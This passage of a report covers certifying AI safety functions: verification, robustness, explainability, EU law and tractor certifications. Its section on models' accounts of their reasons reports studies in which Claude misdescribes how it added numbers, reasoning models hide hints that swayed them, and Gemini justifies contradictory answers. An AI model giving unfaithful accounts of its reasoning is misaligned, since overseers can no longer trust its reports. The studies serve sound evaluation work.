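| Sort small photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million parameters | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classify ordinary photographs | VGG-16, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

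The VGG-16 result shows that a large network can sometimes be verified, but it covered only 18 problems, some of which changed just one pixel. The traffic-sign networks were much smaller, but the verifier found altered images that were misclassified in 36 of 45 cases. These images are useful to developers because each one is a failure they can study.

Full-size detectors remain too difficult to verify. A camera with 1,280 × 720 pixels produces about 340 times as many values as the competition's small detector received. *LipSSD* cites a runway detector that researchers verified on crops of 128 × 128 pixels, and concludes that such work is "not yet applicable to large detection models".

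Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes:

| Change allowed per value | Correct on unchanged images | Correct, and provably so under every allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 grey levels | 84% | 66% |
| 8 grey levels | 57% | 35% |

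A detector that missed more people in clear weather in exchange for proofs about faint noise would make the site vehicle more dangerous.

Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, sometimes because a counterexample was missing or invalid. The winner gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool.

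The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about small image transformers, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers of those problems had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to expose. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks. An assessor should therefore treat the extra 77 proofs as unconfirmed. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that can be checked, which would let an assessor rely on a simple checking program instead of a complicated verifier.

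### From grey levels to fog

A proof about one image covers only images with nearly the same pixel values. If a worker in an orange jacket moves one pixel to the left, the values along his outline may change by 100 grey levels, so a proof that allows changes of up to two levels no longer applies. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), a paper on locating objects from camera images, notes that verification has progressed rapidly but remains limited to such local properties.

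Some researchers have tried to verify robustness to physical changes. In one set of problems in the competition, entrants had to determine whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves or turns slightly. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the site vehicle covers in two microseconds at 18 kilometres an hour.

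A more promising method puts a second network, an image generator, in front of the one under test. The generator turns a few numbers, such as an obstacle's distance and some features of the scene, into a picture. The verifier then only has to consider ranges of those numbers, even though the pictures differ in thousands of values. In the competition's 21 problems of this kind, the winner found eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. The site's developers could use a generator with a setting for fog density, but the proof would cover only the fog that the generator can draw. They would still have to show that the generated fog resembles the fog on the site.

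For natural changes, developers mostly have to rely on tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a simple measure:

robustness = accuracy under change / accuracy under normal conditions

They cap the result at 1. They apply this measure to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, by making tools fail, reordering data and rephrasing instructions. Their wider study of 15 models, which also covers consistency and predictability, found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

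We can use the same ratio to compare image models. Two of the models below come from the monitoring experiments by Dario and colleagues and by Zimmermann and colleagues. The third is a traffic-sign network from the competition. Its developers trained it on German signs and also tested it on signs from other countries.

| Model and change | Correct before | Correct after | Ratio | Increase in errors |
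|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway finder, moderate blur | 80% | 61% | 0.77 | 1.9 times |
| Runway finder, heaviest noise | 80% | 18% | 0.23 | 4.0 times |
| Person detector, sketches, cartoons and bad weather | 64% | 29% | 0.45 | 2.0 times |
| German sign reader, Belgian signs | 96% | 88% | 0.91 | 3.3 times |
| German sign reader, Chinese signs | 96% | 82% | 0.84 | 5.2 times |

Only the runway rows come from deliberately damaged images. The other rows compare different sets of images, so part of the drop may come from images that are harder for other reasons.

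The Chinese signs have the second-best ratio in the table but also the largest increase in errors. A ratio of accuracies is therefore a poor measure of safety, especially when a system is already very accurate. If fog made the site vehicle's detector miss one person in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the ratio would still be above 0.999. For this reason, the detector's requirement sets a limit on misses.

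Accuracy also tends to fall gradually as inputs become less like the training data. Lohn tested image classifiers on such inputs and found no sharp threshold beyond which they failed. Their accuracy sometimes declined no faster than people's did. This makes failures easier to anticipate, but it means developers have to choose where the permitted range of inputs ends.

For fog, the developers might stage 500 approaches at each of three visibilities. Suppose the detector misses nobody at 100 metres, two people at 60 metres and 11 at 40 metres. Two misses in 500 is four times the threshold, so the draft requirement's limit of 60 metres is too low. The developers can raise it to 100 metres or improve the detector. Either way, they still need about 3,000 approaches without a miss at the limit they choose.

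### What the standards and the AI Act ask for

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) distinguishes statistical methods, formal proofs and empirical trials, and calls for developers to state a robustness goal before they plan and run tests. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to check properties, including whether an output stays the same over a range of inputs and how strongly it responds to changes in them. The series helps developers choose a measure and a method, but it does not set the level of robustness a system must reach, such as how much fog a detector must tolerate.

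Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both inside the system and in its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires protection against attacks, including inputs designed to fool the model. "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" leave the range and the threshold open, so technical standards have to supply them.

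Those standards are late. The European Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, an October 2026 briefing. The delay was one reason the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, which postponed the high-risk duties. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

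The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The others, including those for robustness, were still in development in October. The law presumes that companies following a harmonised standard meet the matching legal requirement, which gives them a strong reason to wait for one. The standards bodies' work is also hard for outsiders to follow, and in November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make it more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

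Article 15 may not apply directly to a vehicle like the one on the nuclear site, even inside the EU. The amending regulation moved machinery to a part of the Act under which each industry's own law sets the detailed requirements, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. If the vehicle counts as machinery, its robustness requirements would probably come from the EU's machinery rules.

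### How a safety case can use a proof

A robustness certificate covers only the changes someone thought to list. None of the proofs above would have revealed that the site vehicle ignored people beside the canteen gate, or that its detector could draw one box around two workers. Robustness is also different from correctness. If the detector misses a worker under a tarpaulin, a verifier may prove that it will also miss him in every similar image.

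But these proofs cover any change up to a given size, whatever its cause. A proof for every shift of up to two grey levels covers an ageing sensor, interference from a welding machine, new compression software and a deliberate attack, as long as none of them shifts any value by more than that. Nobody has to list these causes, just as engineers who apply the single-failure criterion need not know why a pump might stop. The proof therefore makes the system's behaviour known within a defined region, although so far the region is small.

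A safety case can use statistics to extend such proofs to images that nobody has verified. Suppose the developers draw 3,000 images at random from 3,000 different encounters, and a verifier proves for each one that no shift of up to two grey levels hides the person. They can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 images from similar encounters lack this protection. They could then spend less time testing faint noise and more on fog and unusual postures. Verifiers are not yet good enough to do this for a full-size detector.

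Proofs are already much stronger for networks with few inputs. In 12 of the competition's problems, tools had to determine whether small control systems with two to six inputs meet safety conditions everywhere in a bounded range of states. Three tools settled all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples. If the site vehicle used a small trained network to choose the braking force from its speed, load, the slope and the distance to a person, a verifier might be able to check every combination of these inputs within the vehicle's limits. The proof would assume that the distance is correct, so the detector would still need the laser scanner and the staged approaches.

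## What can explanations contribute to certification?

If the developers knew why the site vehicle's detector misses a worker under a tarpaulin, they could look for other people it would miss for the same reason, and so find a class of failures from a single case. A proof that the detector will keep missing him does not reveal that reason.

### Four users and what they need

People need explanations for different purposes. Developers want to find failure modes that nobody has listed. An assessor has to check a particular claim in the safety case, for example that the detector does not depend on orange jackets. An operator has to decide whether to trust one output, and an investigator has to work out what happened in an accident. Adelard notes that some of these people query a single result while others audit a whole process. It also warns that an explanation helps an operator only if it is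 correct and the operator can understand it.

"The system shall be explainable" is no easier to test than "the system shall be robust". For the site vehicle, testable requirements might read:

| User | Question | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the detector rely on something nobody intended? | Colleagues plant one fault in each of ten copies of the detector. Engineers with the explanation tool find at least eight, and report a fault in at most one of ten clean copies |
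| Assessor | Does the detector depend on orange jackets? | The explanation names the jacket in at least 95 percent of images where recolouring it hides the person, and in at most 5 percent of the others |
| Operator | The vehicle has stopped because the detector and the scanner disagree. May it drive on? | With a person in the way, operators who see the explanation release the vehicle in fewer than one in 100 staged stops, and less often than operators who see only the camera image |
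| Investigator | What did the detector report, and when? | The vehicle stores the last minute of images, outputs and brake commands, and 300 replayed recordings all give the original outputs |

The assessor's requirement needs both halves. If recolouring the jacket hides a person in only one image out of 100, an explanation that never mentions jackets is right 99 percent of the time but still useless. To support each half with 95 percent confidence, the assessor must test 59 images and find no errors.

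The operator's requirement applies once the vehicle has stopped, because nobody can read an explanation before emergency braking. The investigator mostly needs good records. For example, the NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second from the software's changing classifications, without tracing how the software reached each one.

### A dangerous rule in a readable model

The most direct way to get an explanation is to use a model that people can read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate system made of readable rules exposed a problem. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

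The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Using the rule to send these patients home would have taken away the care that protected them.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to correct this, but they didn't know which other patterns needed correcting. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant patients, like those with asthma, received more intensive care. The project therefore chose logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term for each feature of the patient. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct it by changing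 the weight for asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the probability of death, g converts it into a score, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one feature, such as age, adds to the score. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model has 46 single-feature terms and ten heat maps, few enough for a doctor to look through them all. The doctor can also delete or redraw a term.

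Asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, perhaps because those patients, like asthma patients, receive earlier and more intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference talk, nobody noticed the problem with chest pain in the 1990s because the rule-based system had no rule about it.

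The readable model here was about as accurate as the unreadable ones. Caruana and colleagues measured the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher score than one who survived. This probability was 0.858 for the readable model, 0.849 for the best unreadable model they trained, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same records, so they were roughly level with the readable model.

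The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death would have improved the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients. This is the best argument for readable models in certification. But doctors who read the model spotted the problem because they already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia patients, and they could have missed a harmful pattern that looked sensible.

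It also worked because each feature was meaningful on its own. A camera image contains hundreds of thousands of colour values, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel explains nothing. The site's developers could use such a model to set the braking force from speed, load, slope and distance, but not to find people in images.

### Maps that survive without the model

For image models, developers often use feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. The simplest method takes the gradient

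E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where S is the model's score for an answer such as "person" and x stands for the pixel values. If the score were 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the gradient would be (3, 0.1), so a change in the first value would matter 30 times as much as the same change in the second. Plotted as a picture, these numbers form a saliency map. A variant called Guided Backprop discards negative influences as it works back through the network. GradCAM takes the gradient at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map.

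Such maps have exposed faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, found that a classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. The test pictures carried the tag too, so the test score had hidden the fault, as in the asthma case.

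A saliency map can also look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that explains the classifier's decisions should change as the weights are replaced. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps did, but those from Guided Backprop, and from its combination with GradCAM, stayed almost the same. With integrated gradients, the values in the map changed, but a viewer could still make out the bird from the input photograph.

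Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The maps that failed these tests resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training. An assessor who sees a crisp outline of a worker could easily conclude that the AI system had relied on the worker's shape.

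Randomizing the weights takes little effort, so an assessor can reasonably refuse any attribution method that has not passed this test on the model in question. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites later work showing that the result depends on the data, so the test should not be the only one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to let people trace an answer to patches of the image, and the maps changed a great deal when the weights did. But even a correct map only shows which parts of the image influenced the answer. If it highlights a worker's chest, the cause could be the colour of his jacket, its reflective stripes or the shape of his body.

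### Changing the input and looking inside

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if a detector missed a worker in pale overalls, the explanation might be that it would have reported him had his overalls been dark. The developers can test this by putting the same worker in dark overalls and repeating the scenario. If the detector now reports him, they have found a trigger for the failure, pale clothing against a pale wall, and can add it to their test plan.

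The weakness is that many changes may work equally well. A step to the left or a passing cloud might also have made the worker visible. A search program returns whichever change its designers made easiest to find. If the developers edit the image digitally, the traces of editing alone may change the output.

Language models can write counterfactuals about their own decisions, proposing edits to the input that would change the outcome. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed edits that actually changed their decisions. One prompting method produced smaller edits that matched human reasons better but changed the decision less often, so a reviewer who judged the explanations by how sensible they seemed would have preferred the less accurate ones.

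Researchers can also look inside a network for patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as orange cloth, then suppress one pattern and see how the output changes. If suppressing the pattern for orange cloth made a third of the site detector's reports disappear, the developers would have good evidence that the detector depends on jackets.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced some invented answers to an unexpected fault. The researchers were surprised to find that the model declines to answer by default. Internal features that respond to familiar names switch this default off. When a name is familiar but the model has few facts about it, these features still suppress the refusal, and the model makes something up. The researchers confirmed this by activating the features for an unfamiliar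 name, which made the model invent facts about that person too.

Developers need findings like this one because they can test the trigger it identifies, which is a name the model recognizes but knows little about. However, the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. So if such an analysis finds no fault in the site's detector, that is weak evidence that the detector has no faults.

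### A model's own account of its reasons

The same study compared Claude's internal activity with its explanation of how it did a sum. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly, and when the researchers asked how, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. This explanation was wrong. Internally, one pathway had estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit.

The site's detector cannot write explanations, but a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, could drive a vehicle or advise its operators. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten such models with part of the input missing. One task had 55 questions about traffic scenes filmed by six cameras. Each model answered from three of the views and stated what it would answer with all six. When the models then received the missing views, 28.7 percent of the answers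 changed in the median case, although the models had predicted a change for fewer than 10 percent. The driving task is small, but answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input.

This rules out certifying a vehicle that keeps driving after a camera fails and relies on the model's output as evidence that the remaining cameras are enough.

Most tests of whether a model's stated reasons are accurate add a hint to a question and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges its influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another AI model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged this in 69.7 percent of those cases, with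 rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

The figure depends on the counting method, and a second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6 percent. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers, so operators who see only the final answer would miss most of them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and can mention a hint that had no influence. This is a fair objection to treating Young's figures as a general measure of honesty, but it matters less to an assessor who needs to know whether the model will disclose one particular factor.

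Stated reasons can also be wrong when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to both questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It justified one answer by comparing hemispheres and the other by arguing that "south of" means little across continents. Systematic contradictions like this appeared in 0.04 percent of pairs (two pairs) for the best model and 13 percent for the worst.

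The evidence is not all negative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They compared the accuracy of predictions with and without the explanation:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions of a model's answers are right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 85 percent with them, the gain is 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 25 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two respects, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five AI models that made the predictions.

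*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make explanations more faithful through training. The paper counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions an added word or phrase exactly when that addition changed the answer. The assessor's requirement above follows the same logic. Training two small models on this rule raised the correlation between an addition's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation from near zero to as much as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new questions but mostly not to other kinds of influence, so an assessor should test disclosure with kinds of influence that the developers did not use in training.

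### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A person who can predict a model well may still fail to notice its mistakes. In a human study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations made people better at predicting a model's answers and also more confident. That added confidence can be a drawback when the person's task is to doubt the output.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, directly tested how well people catch a model's errors. In their experiments, about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these participants.

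Experts do not seem to be immune. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged some patients without AI and others with an AI model's diagnosis. Clinicians chosen at random also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the diagnosis. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent.

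| AI model | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which could have alerted the clinicians to the bias. But with the heat maps, the clinicians recovered only about two of the 11 points they had lost, a difference that was not statistically significant.

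In Adelard's account of how people handle errors, an operator first has to sense that something may be wrong, then confirm it, and only then look for the cause. Explanations help most with the last step, but the operator may never suspect an error that looks plausible. On the site vehicle, a simple alarm when the detector and the scanner disagree would probably catch more errors than a heat map on every image. The operator could then use the heat map to investigate the disagreement. The IAEA adds that a person who accepts every recommendation from an AI system is not a backstop, so the evaluation has to include the operator's performance.

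### What regulators and standards ask for

The IAEA states in its 2025 guidance that explainability usually takes priority over accuracy in safety-critical applications. It also expects developers to understand how an explanation method works before they use it to support a safety claim. This would rule out a saliency map that nobody has tested by randomizing the model's weights.

Adelard's March 2026 study for ONR suggests that there is little to prioritise. It concludes that current AI "cannot provide a meaningful explanation" of why it produced an output, and that complex models are unlikely to do so in future because their behaviour comes from data and not from an understanding of the plant. The measured gains in predicting language models' behaviour suggest that this is too sweeping, but an explanation that misleads even one time in 20 cannot support a claim about failures that may happen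 once in 10,000 encounters. Both documents describe simple models such as decision trees as easier to explain, so the IAEA's preference is practical where such a model can do the job.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks, and describe any technical means of explaining the output, where applicable. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard the output and stop the system.

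Neither article names an explanation method or sets the share of errors that people must catch, so a company could supply heat maps, describe them in the instructions and argue that it had met both articles. Given Jabbour and colleagues' results, an assessor should ask for a trial in which operators face wrong outputs, like the one required for the site vehicle.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in 2025, describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods can serve those aims at each stage of a system's life. It gives guidance but sets no thresholds, so developers still have to choose their own.

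### Readable models or tested performance

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that high-stakes uses should rely on models that people can read. A separate explanation of an unreadable model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features, and the pneumonia results support her.

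London (2019), by contrast, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that regulators should ask for careful evidence of accuracy in a defined use, because plausible accounts of mechanisms have often misled medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because experience showed that it worked, before anyone knew how.

The asthma rule is a problem for London's position if "tested" means tested on old records. Reading the model exposed the rule without harming anyone, whereas a trial in which the model decided whom to admit would have exposed it only after patients with asthma had gone home without treatment. Rudin's position is harder to apply to camera images, where a map of the patches that influenced the model is still far from a rule that a doctor or engineer can check.

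Suppose the site's developers could build a readable detector that missed one person in 500, while the unreadable one missed one in 1,000. To keep the system within the limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters, the laser scanner would then have to miss no more than one in 20 of the people the detector missed, instead of one in ten. Showing this would require the scanner to detect all of 59 such people in trials, instead of 29. The readable detector would justify the stricter requirement and extra trials only if reading it exposed faults that the trials would not.

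For the braking-force model, the developers should choose the readable version unless tests show that it performs worse. For the detector, explanations are most useful before the trials, for identifying suspected triggers to stage in the closed yard. In the safety case, the results of those trials should count as evidence, but untested explanations should not.

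## Which AI safety functions have been accepted so far?

By December 2026, the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD had accepted a trained model in almost the same job as the site vehicle's detector. It certified the Oxford company Oxa's driverless terminal tractor, which tows trailers around ports and distribution centres. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the tractor uses AI to detect obstacles and avoid collisions. TÜV SÜD assessed both functions and the tractor's cybersecurity.

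The certificate covers one specified configuration of the tractor, according to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026). Oxa takes responsibility for the whole tractor, not just the software. Companies that use it still have to assess the risks in their own yards, because a fenced container terminal poses different risks from a depot where drivers walk between trailers at night.

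Neither article gives the safety standard TÜV SÜD applied, the integrity level the tractor reached, how often the AI misses a person, or whether a conventional scanner backs up the AI. The scanner matters most, because if it catches most of the people the AI misses, the AI's acceptable miss rate is much higher. If there is no scanner, TÜV SÜD has accepted a claim about a trained model alone, a kind of claim that Adelard considers very unlikely to succeed in nuclear work.

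Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, calls the certificate a world first. According to Browning, TÜV SÜD makes the narrower claim that this is the first machinery TÜV SÜD has certified in which AI performs safety functions. Business Quarter attributes the same claim to Oxa.

### Four tractors and one certifier

Companies sometimes describe an approval more generously than the body that gave it, so the certifier's exact words matter. In July 2025, the Munich company Fernride announced that it was the first to receive TÜV SÜD certification for an autonomous terminal tractor (Fernride, 2025). Later that month, TÜV SÜD wrote that it had assessed the tractor's safety and cybersecurity concept, and that this assessment prepared for further steps towards the CE mark, which machinery needs for sale in the EU (TÜV SÜD, 2025).

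TÜV SÜD has also approved work by two other makers of driverless yard tractors, Embotech and Outrider. EVMagz gives Embotech's account of its certificate. FreightWaves' *Outrider builds industry-first safety system for driverless yard operations* describes 14 safety mechanisms that Outrider built around its AI because even sophisticated AI can fail unexpectedly. The four approvals cover different things:

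| Company | What TÜV SÜD accepted | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Fernride | A safety and cybersecurity concept | Further steps towards the CE mark |
| Outrider | A process for establishing safety | The final validation under that process |
| Embotech | Functional and electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility, cybersecurity | Whether AI performs any safety function |
| Oxa | One vehicle configuration, with AI in a safety function | The standard, the integrity level and the miss rate |

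Only Oxa's approval clearly covers a trained model inside the safety function. In Outrider's design, much of the protection comes from equipment around the AI, such as redundant hazard detection.

### Europe's rule for learned safety functions

Oxa obtained its certificate just before a change in the law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will still assess most machines themselves, but for six categories they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products. Two of the six cover machine learning that performs safety functions, either in a separately sold component or built into a machine. For a built-in system, the duty covers only that system.

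Conventional devices that detect people are on a less strict list. The maker of an ordinary laser scanner can assess it without a notified body if its design follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, but a learned detector needs a notified body even if it performs better in tests. One ground for putting a high-risk category on the stricter list is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods". Requiring a notified body is a sensible response to unknown failure modes, because the manufacturer has to convince someone other than itself.

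The rule applies to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether it covers the site vehicle's detector, which stops changing once training ends. In a blog post, Cristal Standards (2025) argues that training is a form of evolution, so the rule covers fixed models too. Newman also describes the rule as covering any machinery that relies on machine learning for safety, although a company that already has a certificate benefits if its competitors need one.

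Other clauses support the narrower reading by referring to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards from its "intended evolution" after sale. A manufacturer with a fixed model could therefore argue that it may do its own assessment. The broader reading is better for safety, since a fixed detector's failure modes are just as hard to list as those of one that keeps learning.

The site vehicle would probably come under the Regulation if its site were in the EU. Machinery for nuclear installations is exempt only where complying could undermine nuclear safety. The vehicle's control system would then have to meet several specific duties:

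- It must not act outside its "defined task and movement space".
- It must allow recording of data on its safety decisions, which the owner keeps for a year in case an authority asks.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- Errors in its logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

No camera detector can meet the last duty if "errors" includes every missed person. Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the Regulation requires a design that comes as close as possible. These clauses set no failure rate, so the notified body has to judge whether the design comes close enough.

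### What the assessor sees and the public does not

Manufacturers of products on the stricter list can choose among three procedures. In one of these, type examination, the notified body studies the design and tests a specimen. If the manufacturer has not used harmonised standards, the body must check that the manufacturer's own solution meets the legal requirements. The certificate lasts at most five years. Any change that may affect the machine's conformity needs additional approval. For a learned detector, such changes could include almost any retraining.

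In another procedure, full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the company's system for designing, making and testing its products. The company must report planned changes to that system. A company that retrains its models often might prefer this route, because the notified body approves its process for handling new versions instead of each version. The safety of new versions then depends on the company's own tests. In the third procedure, the notified body examines a single finished machine.

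Neither article states which procedure Oxa used. If it was a type examination, the certificate should answer some of the open questions, because it must list any conditions and the standards or other specifications that the manufacturer applied. The notified body also writes an evaluation report, but may release it only with the manufacturer's agreement. Authorities and other notified bodies can obtain a copy of the certificate, but the procedure gives no such right to dockworkers who work near the tractor.

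Oxa could resolve most of the uncertainty, and help other manufacturers, by publishing the certificate and a summary of the evidence. Michael Hurwitz of PA Consulting told Browning that this kind of partnership between engineers and the authority could set an example for others, but they would need to see the argument to copy it. The partnership is also legally limited, because notified bodies may not offer consultancy that could compromise their independence.

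The first certified tractors are going into live port operations in Dubai, where EU law does not apply. Their record could become the best public evidence about the AI if Oxa reports near misses and interventions as well as accidents.

### Two nuclear exercises

In nuclear power, the two best-known recent cases are exercises, and neither led to an approval. The British one was a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how the participants spent seven months on real proposals from four nuclear companies and wrote parts of mock safety cases. The two uses were reading X-ray images of welds and characterising radioactive waste. All the models were narrow (each performs a single task), and none learns after training.

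| Task | Performance | Other check |
|---|---|---|
| Find defects in X-rays of welds | Target: detect 90% of defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews films with such defects and a sample of the cleared ones |
| Judge how runny waste sludge is | Target: right on at least two of every three drops | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the container |
| Pick out particular items of waste | About 80% detected at present | A gamma detector without AI checks the items that the model identifies |

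The target for welds is the industry's current standard, so the AI would not have to beat existing practice. It is also fairly easy to show that a system meets the target. The system has to find all of 29 representative defects, and one that does may still miss nearly one defect in ten in use.

The radiographer's sample adds little protection for any particular weld. Suppose the AI clears 1,000 films, five of which show a defect that needs repair, and the radiographer checks 50 of the 1,000. The chance that the sample includes any of the five is about 23 percent. Sampling can reveal over time that the AI has got worse, but other layers have to protect against the defects it misses. The developers trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so their tests cannot show how often the AI would flag a sound weld.

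The gamma detector is a better kind of check because it measures radiation, while the AI relies on appearance. But as ONR describes it, the detector checks only the items the AI has identified. At its current detection rate, the AI would miss 20 of every 100 items it should identify, and those might never reach the detector. The current manual process, which combines human inspection with gamma checks, miscategorises no items, and the companies want to keep that number at zero. They could do so by scanning the remaining waste as well.

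The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposals would conflict with Britain's existing rules. This should reassure companies that feared they would need new legislation, but the finding does not cover the models themselves. ONR adds that the report is not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team would assess any real application.

The other exercise, part of a project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, was further from deployment. Regulators, operators and technology companies wrote a mock safety case for a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data, and debated it in two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They discussed whether a plant could use the AI's findings to justify running closer to its operating limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers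 for such a use.

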